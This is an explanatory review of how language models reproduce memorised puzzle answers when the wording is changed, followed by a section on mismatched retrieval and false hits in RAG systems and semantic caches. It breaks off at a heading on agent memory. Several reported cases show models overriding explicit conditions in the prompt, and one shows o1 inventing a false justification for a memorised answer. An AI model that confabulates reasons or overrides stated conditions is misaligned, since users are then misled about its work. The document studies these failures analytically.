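In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) looked directly for recalled material by changing a few words in each of 97 well-known puzzles to make the answer obvious. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver must work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

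Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2. Lowering a number by 1 and raising it by 2 have the same effect on its remainder after division by 3. The three remainders start as 1, 0 and 2, so they stay different. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be zero and have the same remainder, so the answer is no.

The trivial version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple chameleon can now meet a yellow one, which turns the whole island maroon. Gemini 1.5 Pro worked through the remainders anyway and answered no. OpenAI's o1 answered yes but also used remainders and never mentioned the simple pairing.

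All ten models did worse on the trivial puzzles than on the hard ones. The gap ranged from 13 percentage points for o3 (88% on the hard puzzles, 74% on the trivial ones) to 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro (79% and 18%). Four people read the solutions from eight of the models and marked any step or assumption that belonged to the original puzzle. Based on their counts, such material appeared in 73% to 91% of wrong answers, depending on the model.

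The original Linda puzzle describes a woman and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also active in the feminist movement. The first is more likely, because adding a condition can't raise a probability. The trivial version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in that movement. The model o1 chose bank teller and gave the standard explanation about added conditions, which no longer applied.

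### Why rewording the puzzle is a good test

A model might fail a trivial puzzle because it can't do the reasoning. To check this, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles with new settings. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch to the third team when they meet a fan of a different team. The numbers changed too, but two of the groups were still equal in size, so the solution was the same.

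| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 41% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |

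Both trivial versions need the same reasoning, so a model that can't do that reasoning should fail both. Every model scored 5 to 19 points higher after the rewording. The rewording mainly changed the puzzle's resemblance to a famous text, so that resemblance probably caused the extra failures on the first version.

The size of the gain is less reliable because of how the researchers chose the puzzles. They kept a trivial version only if large models got it wrong, and a reworded version only if the model that wrote it could solve it. Models' answers vary from one attempt to the next, so this selection would produce a gain even if recall played no part. For o3, the 5-point gain is only about three puzzles. It would also help to test reworded versions of the hard originals, because if models did better on those too, the gain might come from clearer wording.

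The models still got between 20% and 52% of the reworded puzzles wrong, even though the answers are supposed to be obvious. Resemblance to the original wording therefore leaves many failures unexplained. Some of them may come from a more general tendency to treat anything that looks like a puzzle as difficult.

### A stored answer or a habit of looking for tricks

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a riddle's form is enough to mislead a model. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The trick is that his horse is called Sunday. In the matching plain question, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes after Sunday.

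Nine models answered 30 pairs of questions ten times each. Each pair contained a real riddle and a plain question. On average, the models answered 84.9% of the riddles and 50.7% of the plain questions correctly. Of their wrong answers to the plain questions, 90.8% involved looking for a trick.

The researchers also measured how well each model remembered the riddles. They gave it the first 40% of the words and asked it to continue the text exactly. All nine models could complete the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears" almost word for word. These are the results for all 30:

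| Model | Riddles recalled almost word for word | Accuracy on real riddles | Accuracy on plain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 98% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 75% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73% | 50% |
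| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 74% | 51% |

Models that recalled more riddles were better at solving them, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This is weak evidence that they solved the riddles from memory, because a more capable model could be better at both remembering and reasoning. The results for individual riddles are more useful because general ability can't easily explain them. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of correctly answering the plain version, which is easier, were 24% lower. That would reduce a 50% chance to 43%.

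But memorization alone doesn't determine the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had memorized equally many riddles, yet one got 86% of the plain questions right and the other 35%. A model can evidently memorize a riddle without applying it where it doesn't fit.

There is also some evidence that the format triggers a habit of looking for tricks. Qwen3.5 recalled only one of the 30 riddles almost word for word, but it looked for tricks in about two fifths of the plain questions. It might still have known the answers without the exact wording, since it solved 74% of the real riddles.

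Counting how many wrong answers reuse the original trick would help to separate the two explanations. For example, a model that answers the plain cowboy question by saying the horse is called Monday has probably adapted the stored answer, while one that says the cowboy crossed the international date line has invented a new trick. Fascendini and colleagues recorded only whether each answer used a trick, not whether it was the original one. Another test would be to ask models plain questions in riddle form that don't resemble any existing riddle, because recall couldn't explain wrong answers to those.

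Models sometimes seem to repeat a stored answer and invent a reason for it. An old puzzle asks for the smallest number of ducks that allows two ducks in front of a duck, two ducks behind a duck and one duck in the middle. The answer is three ducks in a row. In Malek and colleagues' trivial version, there are two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left, so there are five ducks. The model o1 gave the original puzzle's answer, three, and made up the explanation that the chicken was really a duck nicknamed "Chicken".

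A wrong answer is clearly a reproduction error only if the model is repeating a stored answer. The error can also come from a habit learned from thousands of riddles. That habit can't be traced to any one of them, and removing a single riddle from the training data would hardly change it.

Models don't always favour the original solution of a published puzzle either. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) describes an experiment that removed clues from public logic puzzles so that each had several valid solutions, including the original one. Three open models, the largest of them gpt-oss-20b, gave the original solution about as often as expected from how they usually search for answers. The differences were all under one percentage point, but the margins of error were about five or six points. It's unclear whether the models had seen these puzzles in training, and a logic grid is much less famous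 than the riddle about the lions.

*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) tested three frontier models on 53 UK Linguistics Olympiad puzzles with examples deleted. The models sometimes gave answers that they couldn't have worked out from the remaining text. They might have memorised the published answers or guessed from patterns in widely used languages, but the study didn't separate these possibilities.

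### Did the models assume a typing error?

A more charitable explanation is that the models detect the change but treat it as a mistake. People sometimes mistype famous puzzles, and when they do, they probably want the usual answer.

Models sometimes explicitly treat an altered puzzle as the original and answer that instead. In one of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' altered puzzles, three ants on the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the question is how likely they are to collide. The intended answer is zero, because they all walk the same way. One model explicitly read the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", as in the original puzzle, and correctly calculated a probability of 3/4 for that version. This seems a reasonable reply to such an odd sentence, particularly since the model made its assumption explicit.

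*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes less reasonable errors, in which models overrode explicit statements in the prompt. One prompt stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs), but a model dismissed this as a typing error and solved the classic puzzle. Another prompt described a pair of rabbits as permanently infertile. A model changed this to temporarily infertile, which let it use the Fibonacci sequence, the standard answer to a puzzle about breeding rabbits.

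Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the best test of this explanation in *Recitation over Reasoning*. They wrote altered versions of 158 simple Chinese problems. In one, two cars drive away from each other instead of towards each other, but the question is still when they will meet. The models they tested scored an average of 52 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals.

The researchers then told the models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and should be read literally. If the models had failed only because they took the changes for typing errors, this should have removed most of the gap. But it raised scores on the altered problems by only about 5 points on average, though some models gained more, such as o1, which went from 30% to 41%. So assuming a mistake probably explains some of the failures, but not most of them. A model might also ignore the instruction,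 and the test would then understate how often it assumes a mistake.

One solution by Claude 3.5 Sonnet is hard to explain as the model correcting the puzzle back to its original form. Four people with supplies, weighing 290 kg in total, want to cross a river. Their boat can carry 100 kg in the original puzzle and 300 kg in Malek and colleagues' trivial version. Claude added up the weights and noted that the total was under 300 kg, but then stated that they couldn't all cross at once. It planned five crossings, one of which carried 170 kg. That load exceeds the original limit, so the model hadn't silently restored it. Claude used the new limit but still split the group across several crossings, as in the original puzzle.

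### How people compare

Fascendini and colleagues also gave their questions to 100 adults, who each answered three riddles and three plain questions on paper. People got 50.5% of the riddles and 80.5% of the plain questions right, whereas the models did better on the riddles. The overall scores were almost the same, at 66% for people and 68% for the models, so they don't show this difference.

This is good evidence that the plain questions weren't confusing. It is weaker evidence that people are less prone than models to recall the wrong answer, because the researchers excluded eight responses from people who already knew the riddle. Most of the remaining participants had no stored answer to recall, whereas the models had probably seen many of the riddles in training. For a fairer comparison, researchers could teach people the original riddles, then test them on the plain versions a week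 later. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also write that models do much worse than people on altered puzzles, but they don't report human scores.

People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. Erickson and Mattson described this in 1981, and it became known as the Moses illusion. It happens even when people have been warned that some questions contain errors, which suggests they aren't just noticing the error and answering the question they think was intended.

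In Luchins's water-jar experiments, published in 1942, people solved several problems using the same three-jar method. Many kept using it when a later problem had a much simpler solution. This is closer to a learned habit than to a stored answer, since the numbers were different each time.

These findings make the models' mistakes look less strange, but they don't show that people would make the same mistakes as often. Few adults would expect a lion to starve in three days, even if they knew the riddle.

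### Newer models and longer reasoning

Newer models generally do better on altered puzzles. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' study, o3 scored twice as high as GPT-4o. Malek and colleagues found that reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, did better on trivial puzzles than most other models. But the reasoning models were often also newer or larger, so these comparisons don't show that the reasoning itself helped.

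It is more informative to compare versions of the same model with and without extended reasoning. The three studies that allow this used different altered problems, so only the two scores in each row are comparable:

| Model | Study | Without extended reasoning | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Jang and colleagues | 68% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | Jang and colleagues | 65% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Jang and colleagues | 73% | 53% |
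| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jang and colleagues | 66% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yan and colleagues | 27% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yan and colleagues | 21% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Malek and colleagues | 53% | 36% |

Reasoning lowered the score considerably in four of the seven comparisons and made little difference in the others. Jang and colleagues' puzzles cover only ten basic ideas, so a model that gets one idea wrong can lose many points. Even so, these comparisons show no sign that longer reasoning fixes the problem in models from early 2025.

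The reasoning models usually did read the changed condition. According to an AI judge, Qwen3-32B's early reasoning reflected the conditions correctly in 96% of its attempts at the altered puzzles, but only 37% of its answers were right. To see what happened in between, Jang and colleagues split each solution into paragraphs and used embeddings to compare them with the correct solutions to the original and altered problems. They then calculated the share of paragraphs that were closer to the original:

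$$S = \frac{\text{paragraphs closer to the original solution}}{\text{all paragraphs}}$$

Accuracy changed little until this share reached about 40%, then fell sharply. In wrong answers from reasoning models, the share also tended to rise as the reasoning went on. One explanation is that a longer solution gives the model more chances to return to the familiar method, and once it has written part of that method, the next part becomes more likely. These are only correlations, though, and a model that is already failing to solve the problem might return to a familiar method because it has found nothing better.

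There seem to be no published results on altered puzzles for the strongest models of late 2026. The closest are Fascendini and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did badly on plain questions, so the problem had not disappeared by early 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 86% suggests that the problem isn't inherent in language models.

Fascendini and colleagues state that none of the nine models used extended reasoning, but they explicitly switched it off only for Qwen3.5. If Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned by default, that might account for some of its lead. But Gemini 2.5 Pro probably reasoned by default too, and it got only 47% of the plain questions right. Running the same 60 questions on current models with reasoning on and off would be inexpensive and would largely settle how much reasoning affects the results.

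### What prompting can repair

In a long prompt, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told models to read the problem twice, show every step, check the answer against the question, and not use memorised solutions or make unstated assumptions. All five open models scored higher on the altered puzzles, with gains ranging from 4.7 points for Llama (30.9% to 35.6%) to 10.1 for InternLM (26.8% to 36.9%). Qwen remained the best of the five but still got 44% of the puzzles wrong. The prompt combined so many instructions that it's unclear which helped.

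Yan and colleagues also found that examples can help. When they showed nine models five other altered problems with their solutions, scores rose by an average of 10 points. Showing the original version of the problem being tested, with its solution, raised scores by 5 points, even though the models could have copied the old answer from the prompt. The gain was 12.5 points when the prompt also guaranteed that the wording was correct. Having both versions in the prompt may make the difference easier to notice.

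Some remedies worsen performance on unaltered problems. Assuring Gemini 2.0 Pro that the wording was correct cut its score on Yan and colleagues' original problems from 82% to 44%, partly because models' responses began to include quibbles over ordinary words such as "fair". When Jang and colleagues cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning short, its accuracy rose from 30% to 51% on altered problems from a mathematics competition but fell from 73% to 29% on the originals.

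If a real problem resembles a famous puzzle, rewording it is probably the safest thing to try. The user could change the names and setting, leave out phrases associated with the puzzle, and see whether the model's answer stays the same. If it changes, at least one answer is wrong, and the one that matches the famous puzzle is more suspect.

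## Document search and answer caches that match by similarity

When a model gives the original solution to a changed puzzle, the match happens somewhere in its weights, where it is hard to inspect. Many products do some of their matching outside the model, in software that searches documents or saved answers. That software can return text that belongs to a different contract, patient or question because it is the closest match.

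### How document search works

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software finds documents for a model to use in its answer. The software splits every document into short passages called chunks, often a few hundred characters long, and stores an embedding of each one. When a question arrives, the software embeds it too, ranks the chunks by their similarity to the question and pastes the top few into the prompt. The model then writes an answer based on those chunks, so it can use documents that weren't in its training data without having the whole archive in its prompt.

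Splitting a document removes context. A confidentiality agreement may name the company only on its first page and call the other party "the Recipient" from then on. Once the software has separated a later clause from the rest, the clause's text doesn't show which contract it came from.

Standard wording makes the chunks even harder to tell apart. As a simplified example, suppose the embedding of a hospital discharge note is the sum of two parts. One has length $b$ and represents the hospital's standard wording, which is the same in every note. The other has length $f$ and represents the patient's own facts. If two patients' facts are unrelated, so that those parts are at right angles to each other and to the standard wording, the similarity score of their notes is

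$$\cos = \frac{b^2}{b^2+f^2}$$

With $b=5$ and $f=1$, the score is 25/26, or about 0.96, even though the patients have nothing in common. Real embeddings don't divide so neatly, but Chakraborty, Nath and colleagues (2025) note in *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* that long shared templates can dominate embeddings and make unrelated prompts look similar.

### The right kind of clause from the wrong contract

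In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) measured document-level retrieval mismatch, the share of retrieved chunks that don't come from the document containing the answer. In a pool of 362 documents, a standard system had a mismatch rate of over 95% on questions about non-disclosure agreements, compared with about 99.7% for picking documents at random.

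In one example, the question asked whether Evelozcity's non-disclosure agreement allowed the recipient to develop similar information independently. The top result was the title of another company's agreement. That title contained the words "non-disclosure agreement", while the correct clause contained neither those words nor "Evelozcity". The legal experts on the team suspect that the mismatch rate is high because these agreements use standard wording and are nearly identical apart from a few details.

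The mismatch rate can overstate errors in long lists of results. Reuter and colleagues retrieved up to 64 chunks per question, but a contract that splits into only 20 chunks can't fill 64 places, so even a perfect ranking would have a mismatch rate of 69%. This doesn't explain the Evelozcity result, where the first chunk was wrong.

To restore some of the lost context, they had GPT-4o-mini summarize each document in about 150 characters, then put that summary in front of each of the document's chunks before computing the embeddings. With a summary that named Evelozcity, the search found the correct clause. Across four kinds of legal document, the summaries roughly halved the mismatch rate. With the chosen settings, 19% of retrieved chunks still came from the wrong document, and the search found only 42% of the relevant text on average.

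Summaries designed with legal experts were no better overall. Reuter and colleagues had expected them to work better because they listed distinguishing details such as the parties, the duration and the governing law. In the Evelozcity example, these summaries led to the right contract but to its opening paragraph, which was the wrong passage. One possible reason is that a dense summary takes up too much of the embedding and hides what the chunk itself is about.

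Keyword search helped only slightly. When it accounted for three quarters of the ranking, the mismatch rate fell from 19.3% to 18.2%, but the share of relevant text found also fell, from 42% to 37%.

If the user has already specified a contract or patient, the software can search only the documents for that contract or patient. If the documents are labeled correctly, this excludes text from other contracts or patients. This should be standard for patient records. It doesn't help when the user is trying to find out which document contains the answer.

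### How wrong passages affect the answer

Reuter and colleagues tested only the search, not the answers. A failed search doesn't always produce a wrong answer, because a model can sometimes ignore a bad passage or rely on what it learned in training.

Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues (2026), in *UNREAL*, tested both stages. They asked Nemotron-3.5-Lightning questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. On one set of questions, it answered 29.9% correctly with no passages and 57.5% with only the right ones. With the top five passages from each of three common search methods, it scored between 28.2% and 29.1%, no better than with no passages. Using the model's internal states to rank the passages raised the score to 42.0%.

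The poor scores could mean that the searches missed the right passages or that wrong passages misled the model. In another test that always included the right passage, wrong passages chosen by similarity lowered the score more than the same number of random ones, and the gap widened as more were added. This fits the earlier evidence on look-alike statements. Adding random passages doesn't reliably help, since *The Powerless Noise* (2026) reports that the large gains found in earlier work disappear in several modern models.

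Retrieving more passages is a trade-off. In Kinderman and colleagues' tests of Nemotron-3-Nano, accuracy first rose with the number of passages retrieved, because the search found more of the evidence, and then fell as distractors accumulated.

A search can also harm an answer by displacing useful text from the prompt. In *LUCID* (2026), GPT-5-mini judged whether individual steps in a solution were correct. Its accuracy fell from 76.6% to 55.0% when similar-looking steps from other problems replaced the earlier steps of the same solution in the prompt. Adding the earlier steps back raised accuracy to 69.9%. The researchers attribute the remaining 6.7-point loss to the irrelevant examples, though some of it might have occurred with any extra examples, similar or not.

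*StrucChunk* (2026) cites a study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal tools, with retrieval failures behind roughly 40% to 50% of errors. If those percentages refer to the same errors, failed searches contributed to errors in about 7% to 17% of answers. These failures may include searches that missed a relevant passage as well as searches that matched the wrong document.

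### How a semantic cache works

A semantic cache stores each question with its answer and an embedding of the question. When a new question arrives, the software embeds it and finds the most similar stored question. If the similarity score is above a threshold, such as 0.9, the match is called a hit and the software returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it runs the model and stores the new question and answer.

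*vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Which city is Canada's capital?" and "What is the capital of Canada?" With a cache that requires identical wording, the model would have to answer both questions, while a semantic cache, which matches questions by similarity, can reuse the first answer for the second. Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure and Alibaba's Higress offer semantic caching, according to *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026).

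A false hit is a cached answer returned for a question it doesn't answer. It can do more direct harm than a bad search result, because the stored answer goes to the user without passing through a model first. It also meets both conditions for a reproduction error, since the answer fits an earlier question and would change if someone deleted the cache entry.

Even a low rate of false hits adds up. Suppose a company receives 10,000 questions, the cache answers 60% of them, and 2% of those answers are wrong:

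$$10{,}000 \times 0.60 \times 0.02 = 120$$

The cache saves the company 6,000 runs of the model but gives 120 wrong answers. If a run costs one cent, the company saves 60 dollars, or 50 cents per wrong answer. A higher hit rate wouldn't change the saving per wrong answer, which depends only on the cost of a run and the share of hits that are wrong. Saving 50 cents per wrong answer might be well worth it for film trivia, but it would be a terrible trade for questions about drug doses. The model would probably have got a few of the 120 wrong too, so the cache adds slightly fewer than 120 errors.

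### Why prefix caching is different

Many AI providers offer another kind of caching, usually called prompt caching or prefix caching, which doesn't have this problem. It lets them discount repeated instructions, which makes it cheaper to judge items one at a time.

In most language models, the keys and values computed for a token depend only on that token and the text before it. If two prompts begin with the same 5,000 tokens, the provider can save the keys and values for those tokens from the first prompt and reuse them for the second. The model still processes the rest of the second prompt and writes a new answer. If the prompts instead first differ at token 3,000, the provider can reuse only the keys and values before that point.

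Prefix caching reuses computation for identical text, while a semantic cache reuses an answer for similar text. Some document-search systems also reuse computation for passages in the middle of a prompt. This is harder because the saved values depend on the text that preceded the passage when they were computed. Chakraborty and colleagues mention two such systems, Cache-Craft and CacheBlend, which recompute some of those values.

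### Why no threshold is safe

Zhang and colleagues distinguish a new question's similarity to a stored question from what they call cache-hit validity. A hit is valid only if the stored answer fully satisfies the new question, including any constraints and instructions.

Suppose a printer company's cache contains the question "How do I replace the black cartridge in a P200?" and an answer whose first step is to open the front cover. Two customers then ask new questions. The similarity scores in this example are invented.

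| New question | Similarity to the stored question | Is the stored answer right? |
|---|---|---|
| How do I replace the black cartridge in a P300? | 0.95 | No, the P300 opens at the back |
| My P200 is out of black ink. What now? | 0.86 | Yes |

A threshold of 0.90 would accept the wrong match and reject the right one. A threshold of 0.85 would accept both, and 0.96 would reject both. No threshold gets both decisions right, because it would have to be no higher than 0.86 and also above 0.95.

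Right and wrong matches often have overlapping similarity scores. Schroeder and colleagues found heavy overlap in a test with 45,000 classification prompts. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) concludes that a single threshold either allows too many errors or is so strict that the cache accepts little more than exact repeats.

A better formula for comparing the two embeddings can help only if the relevant detail is still in them. Zhang and colleagues express this limit using mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If $V$ is whether the hit is valid, $X$ is the full text of both questions and the stored answer, and $Z$ is the pair of embeddings, then

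$$I(V;Z) \le I(V;X)$$

Embeddings contain no more information about validity than the text they came from, and they may contain less. If an embedding barely reflects the difference between "P200" and "P300", software that uses only the embeddings can't recover it. But the cache usually also keeps the original text, so a later check can still find the difference.

A cached answer can be wrong even when the new question gets a perfect similarity score. "Is the office open today?" may need a different answer tomorrow, "What is my balance?" needs a different one for each customer, and the answer to "How do I fix it?" depends on the rest of the chat. Developers should keep such questions out of a shared cache or require the date, customer or conversation to match too.

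People can also exploit the fact that a cached answer may match a new question without being valid for it, by planting a harmful answer in the cache. Zhang and colleagues mainly study defences against such attacks, but ordinary questions can cause false hits too.

### False hits in tests and products

Chakraborty and colleagues ran a test with 10,000 shopping requests, each asking to buy an item below a certain price. In one version, only the item and price changed between requests. In another, the phrasing varied as well. A semantic cache was bound to fail the test because no request appeared twice and the expected response to each was its item and price limit.

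GPTCache, a popular semantic cache, returned stored answers to 91% of the requests that shared a template, even with a similarity threshold of 0.95. All of these answers were wrong, because no stored answer fitted a new request. The result shows how easily a shared template can push scores above a strict threshold. The test didn't measure how often false hits occur in ordinary traffic, where some questions repeat.

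GenCache stores small programs instead of answers. It groups similar requests, along with their responses. Once a group has at least four examples, GPT-4o writes a program that picks out the details that vary between requests and inserts them into the usual response. A model then checks the program on the same examples, and by default GenCache accepts it if at least half of the outputs are right. For a new request, GenCache finds the closest group, checks that the request fits the group's text pattern and runs the program.

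| Method | Hits, same phrasing | Share of hits wrong | Hits, varied phrasing | Share of hits wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTCache | 90.9% | 100% | 88.7% | 100% |
| GenCache | 97.8% | 2.0% | 83.7% | 7.8% |
| GenCache with feedback | 82.4% | 0.4% | 68.3% | 4.4% |

In the version with feedback, GPT-4.1 checked the answers, and GenCache deleted any program that produced a wrong one. This reduced both errors and cache hits, and checking every answer with a model would cancel much of the saving from caching.

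GenCache's errors are also different. To find the item a user wanted, one of its programs looked for the words after "buy", "need" or a similar verb. Given "want a wireless headphone. need it in black", it returned "it in black". This isn't a reproduction error, because those words came from the current request. GenCache suits repetitive tasks with predictable responses, and Chakraborty and colleagues accept that ordinary semantic caching works better for free-form chat.

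The researchers also tested GenCache in FLASH, an agent that diagnoses faults in cloud services, using 298 incidents that Microsoft had collected over two months. The cache cut the average diagnosis time by about a quarter. In three incidents, a cache hit led the agent to the wrong troubleshooting document, and the diagnosis failed. These failures did no damage because the researchers had disabled the agent's ability to make repairs. An agent that could restart servers or change settings would need a stricter check.

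*SemanticALLI* (Chillara, Kline and colleagues, 2026) describes a marketing system from the company PMG that builds dashboards from written requests. The requests "Show DDA Revenue by channel" and "Show GA4 Revenue by channel" have a similarity score of about 0.96, but they use incompatible methods of crediting sales to advertising. A semantic cache with a threshold of 0.90 would treat them as a match and could show a manager the wrong revenue figures. PMG's system rejects the match because it also compares the names of the measures.

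Detailed public accounts of false hits reaching customers seem to be rare. This is weak evidence that false hits themselves are rare, because a stored answer can look just like a new one. A company that records the stored question and similarity score for every hit could investigate a complaint by deleting the suspect entry and asking the customer's question again.

### Learning a threshold for each stored question

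Schroeder and colleagues found that the best threshold varies widely from one stored question to another. Their system, vCache, therefore learns a separate rule for each. When it runs the model on a new question, it also checks whether the closest stored answer would have matched the model's. For each stored question, it uses these results to estimate the probability $p$ that the stored answer is right at similarity $s$:

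$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(s-t)}}$$

This is an S-shaped curve. The probability is 50% when the similarity equals $t$, and a larger $\gamma$ makes the curve steeper. vCache has few results for a new entry, so it uses a cautious estimate.

The operator chooses the highest acceptable error rate, $\delta$. To stay within it, vCache runs the model with a probability of at least

$$\tau = \frac{(1-\delta)-p}{1-p}$$

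Suppose $\delta$ is 2% and $p$, the chance that the stored answer is right, is 95%. Then $\tau$ is 0.03/0.05, or 60%. The system runs the model 60% of the time and returns the stored answer the other 40%. Since 5% of those stored answers are wrong, the overall error rate is 2%. If $p$ is at least 98%, the system can always use the stored answer.

Schroeder and colleagues tested vCache with models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on chatbot prompts, classification tasks and web searches. vCache's error rate stayed within the chosen limit, while GPTCache's kept rising as more prompts arrived. Compared with systems that use a fixed threshold, vCache had 12.5 times as many hits or 26 times fewer errors in the best cases.

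The printer questions would still be difficult for vCache. Its curve always rises with similarity, so it would rate the stored answer as more likely to be correct for the P300 question, with a similarity of 0.95, than for the reworded P200 question, with a similarity of 0.86. After enough errors, it would reuse this entry less often and run the model instead. That would keep the error rate down, but it would also lose valid hits.

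### What the error limit covers

The error limit in vCache applies to all questions, including those the model answers, so a cache that answered only 1% of questions, all wrongly, would still meet a 1% limit.

Results from *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) show how much this matters. The paper compares vCache with a newer method called Surplus. Dividing the error rate by the hit rate gives the share of hits that were wrong, assuming the paper counts errors over all questions as vCache does. These are the results with a 1% limit, using one of three orderings of the chatbot prompts:

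| Questions | vCache hits | Share of hits wrong | Surplus hits | Share of hits wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 6.7% | 9% | 8.5% | 8% |
| Classification | 14.4% | 4% | 17.3% | 3% |
| Web searches | 5.4% | 7% | 12.3% | 4% |
| Quora questions | 0.4% | 48% | 3.9% | 15% |

Both methods stayed well within the limit on every set. But nearly half of vCache's few hits on the Quora questions were wrong, so a user who received a stored answer had little reason to trust it. The hit rates are also far below the 60% in the cost example. Anyone choosing a cache needs to know the share of hits that are wrong as well as the overall error rate.

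The limit also covers only whether cached answers agree with the model's, not whether they are correct. *Many Steps into One* (2026) describes a re-implementation of vCache in which 62% to 92% of hits did not match the correct answer. The model itself was right only 8% to 38% of the time, so the cache was mostly repeating the model's mistakes. These repeated mistakes aren't false hits, because the stored answers were just as wrong for the original questions. Switching to a better model won't fix them unless someone also clears the cache.

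vCache's guarantee assumes that the mix of questions stays the same and that the S-shaped curve fits well. A product update or a change in the law can suddenly make a stored answer wrong, however often it was right before. The cautious estimates provide some protection. *Many Steps into One* reports that removing them raised the hit rate to about 85%, but accuracy fell below the model's own and between 100 and 536 answers in every 10,000 were out of date.

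### Checking more than one score

Instead of adjusting the threshold, developers can improve the comparison. In *MVR-cache*, Noshad, Zheng and Wu (2026) trained a small model to split each prompt into pieces, each with its own embedding. The software matches every piece of one prompt with the most similar piece of the other and averages the similarity scores. It then repeats this in the opposite direction and takes the mean of the two averages.

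With the printer questions, "replace the black cartridge" might score 1.00 against the same words, while "in a P300" scores only 0.70 against "in a P200", for an average of 0.85. If the pieces of the reworded P200 question scored 0.90 each, the right match would now rank above the wrong one, and a threshold between 0.85 and 0.90 would separate them. This depends on the model number standing out in the embeddings of the shorter pieces, which won't always happen.

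In a real example, a single embedding matched a favourable review of a crime drama with an unfavourable one, because both were about the same kind of programme. Comparing the reviews piece by piece matched it with another favourable review instead. MVR-cache uses vCache's rule to decide whether to accept a match. With a 1% error limit, its hit rate was up to 37% higher than vCache's.

The practical gain was smaller, with total processing time falling by 6% on the classification prompts and by about 2% or less on the other three sets, because running the model on the remaining questions still took most of the time. The splitting model also needed 3,000 labelled training prompts from each dataset, although a model trained on one question-answering set still worked on another.

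When a few terms determine the answer, requiring an exact match on those terms is simpler. PMG's system does this for the names of measures, which separates "CPC", the cost per click, from "CPM", the cost per thousand views. Chillara and colleagues didn't test the parts of their search separately, so it's unclear how many false hits this rule prevents. The rule also requires someone to know which terms matter. A printer company could easily list its model numbers, but a general chatbot has no such list.

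PMG's system also looks for exact matches rather than similar ones in its second stage. It first turns the request into a structured description of the measures, filters and charts required, then looks for an identical description in the cache. None of the 500 test requests exactly repeated an earlier one, but 83% of the 4,841 lookups for charts and other dashboard parts found an exact match. This stage can't confuse two measures if the description names them correctly, but an error in the description would still affect the chart.

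A language model can also read the stored question and answer before the software reuses them. In Köster, Liu and colleagues' *MemBoost* (2026), a small model either answers using the stored material or passes the question to a larger model. With Qwen3.5-2B as the small model and Qwen3-14B as the larger one, the system scored 76.7% on the least repetitive set of requests, compared with 76.4% for the larger model alone. But the 5,000 requests came from only 768 exam questions, so exact repeats were common and the test provides little evidence about near misses such as the P200 and P300.

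Having a model check each match takes time and money. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* warns that making users wait for this check removes much of the benefit in interactive products. The cost can still be reasonable if the checking model is small. If a check costs a tenth as much as a full answer and the cache finds an acceptable match for 60% of questions, the saving falls from 60% to 54%, ignoring the cost of rejected matches. For the printer company, noticing that the customer has a P300 would be well worth losing those 6 percentage points.

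## Agents that repeat stored past work

An agent (a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools) usually reuses old work less directly than a semantic cache, which returns an old answer unchanged. Many agents have a memory of finished tasks and what the agent did in each. When a new task arrives, software searches this memory for the most similar past tasks and puts their records in the prompt as demonstrations. After the agent completes the new task, the software may store the result as another record.

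When an agent stores its own past work in memory, one wrong output can become a demonstration for the next task. Copy bias can therefore do more damage in such an agent than in a single prompt.

### How closely agents follow their records

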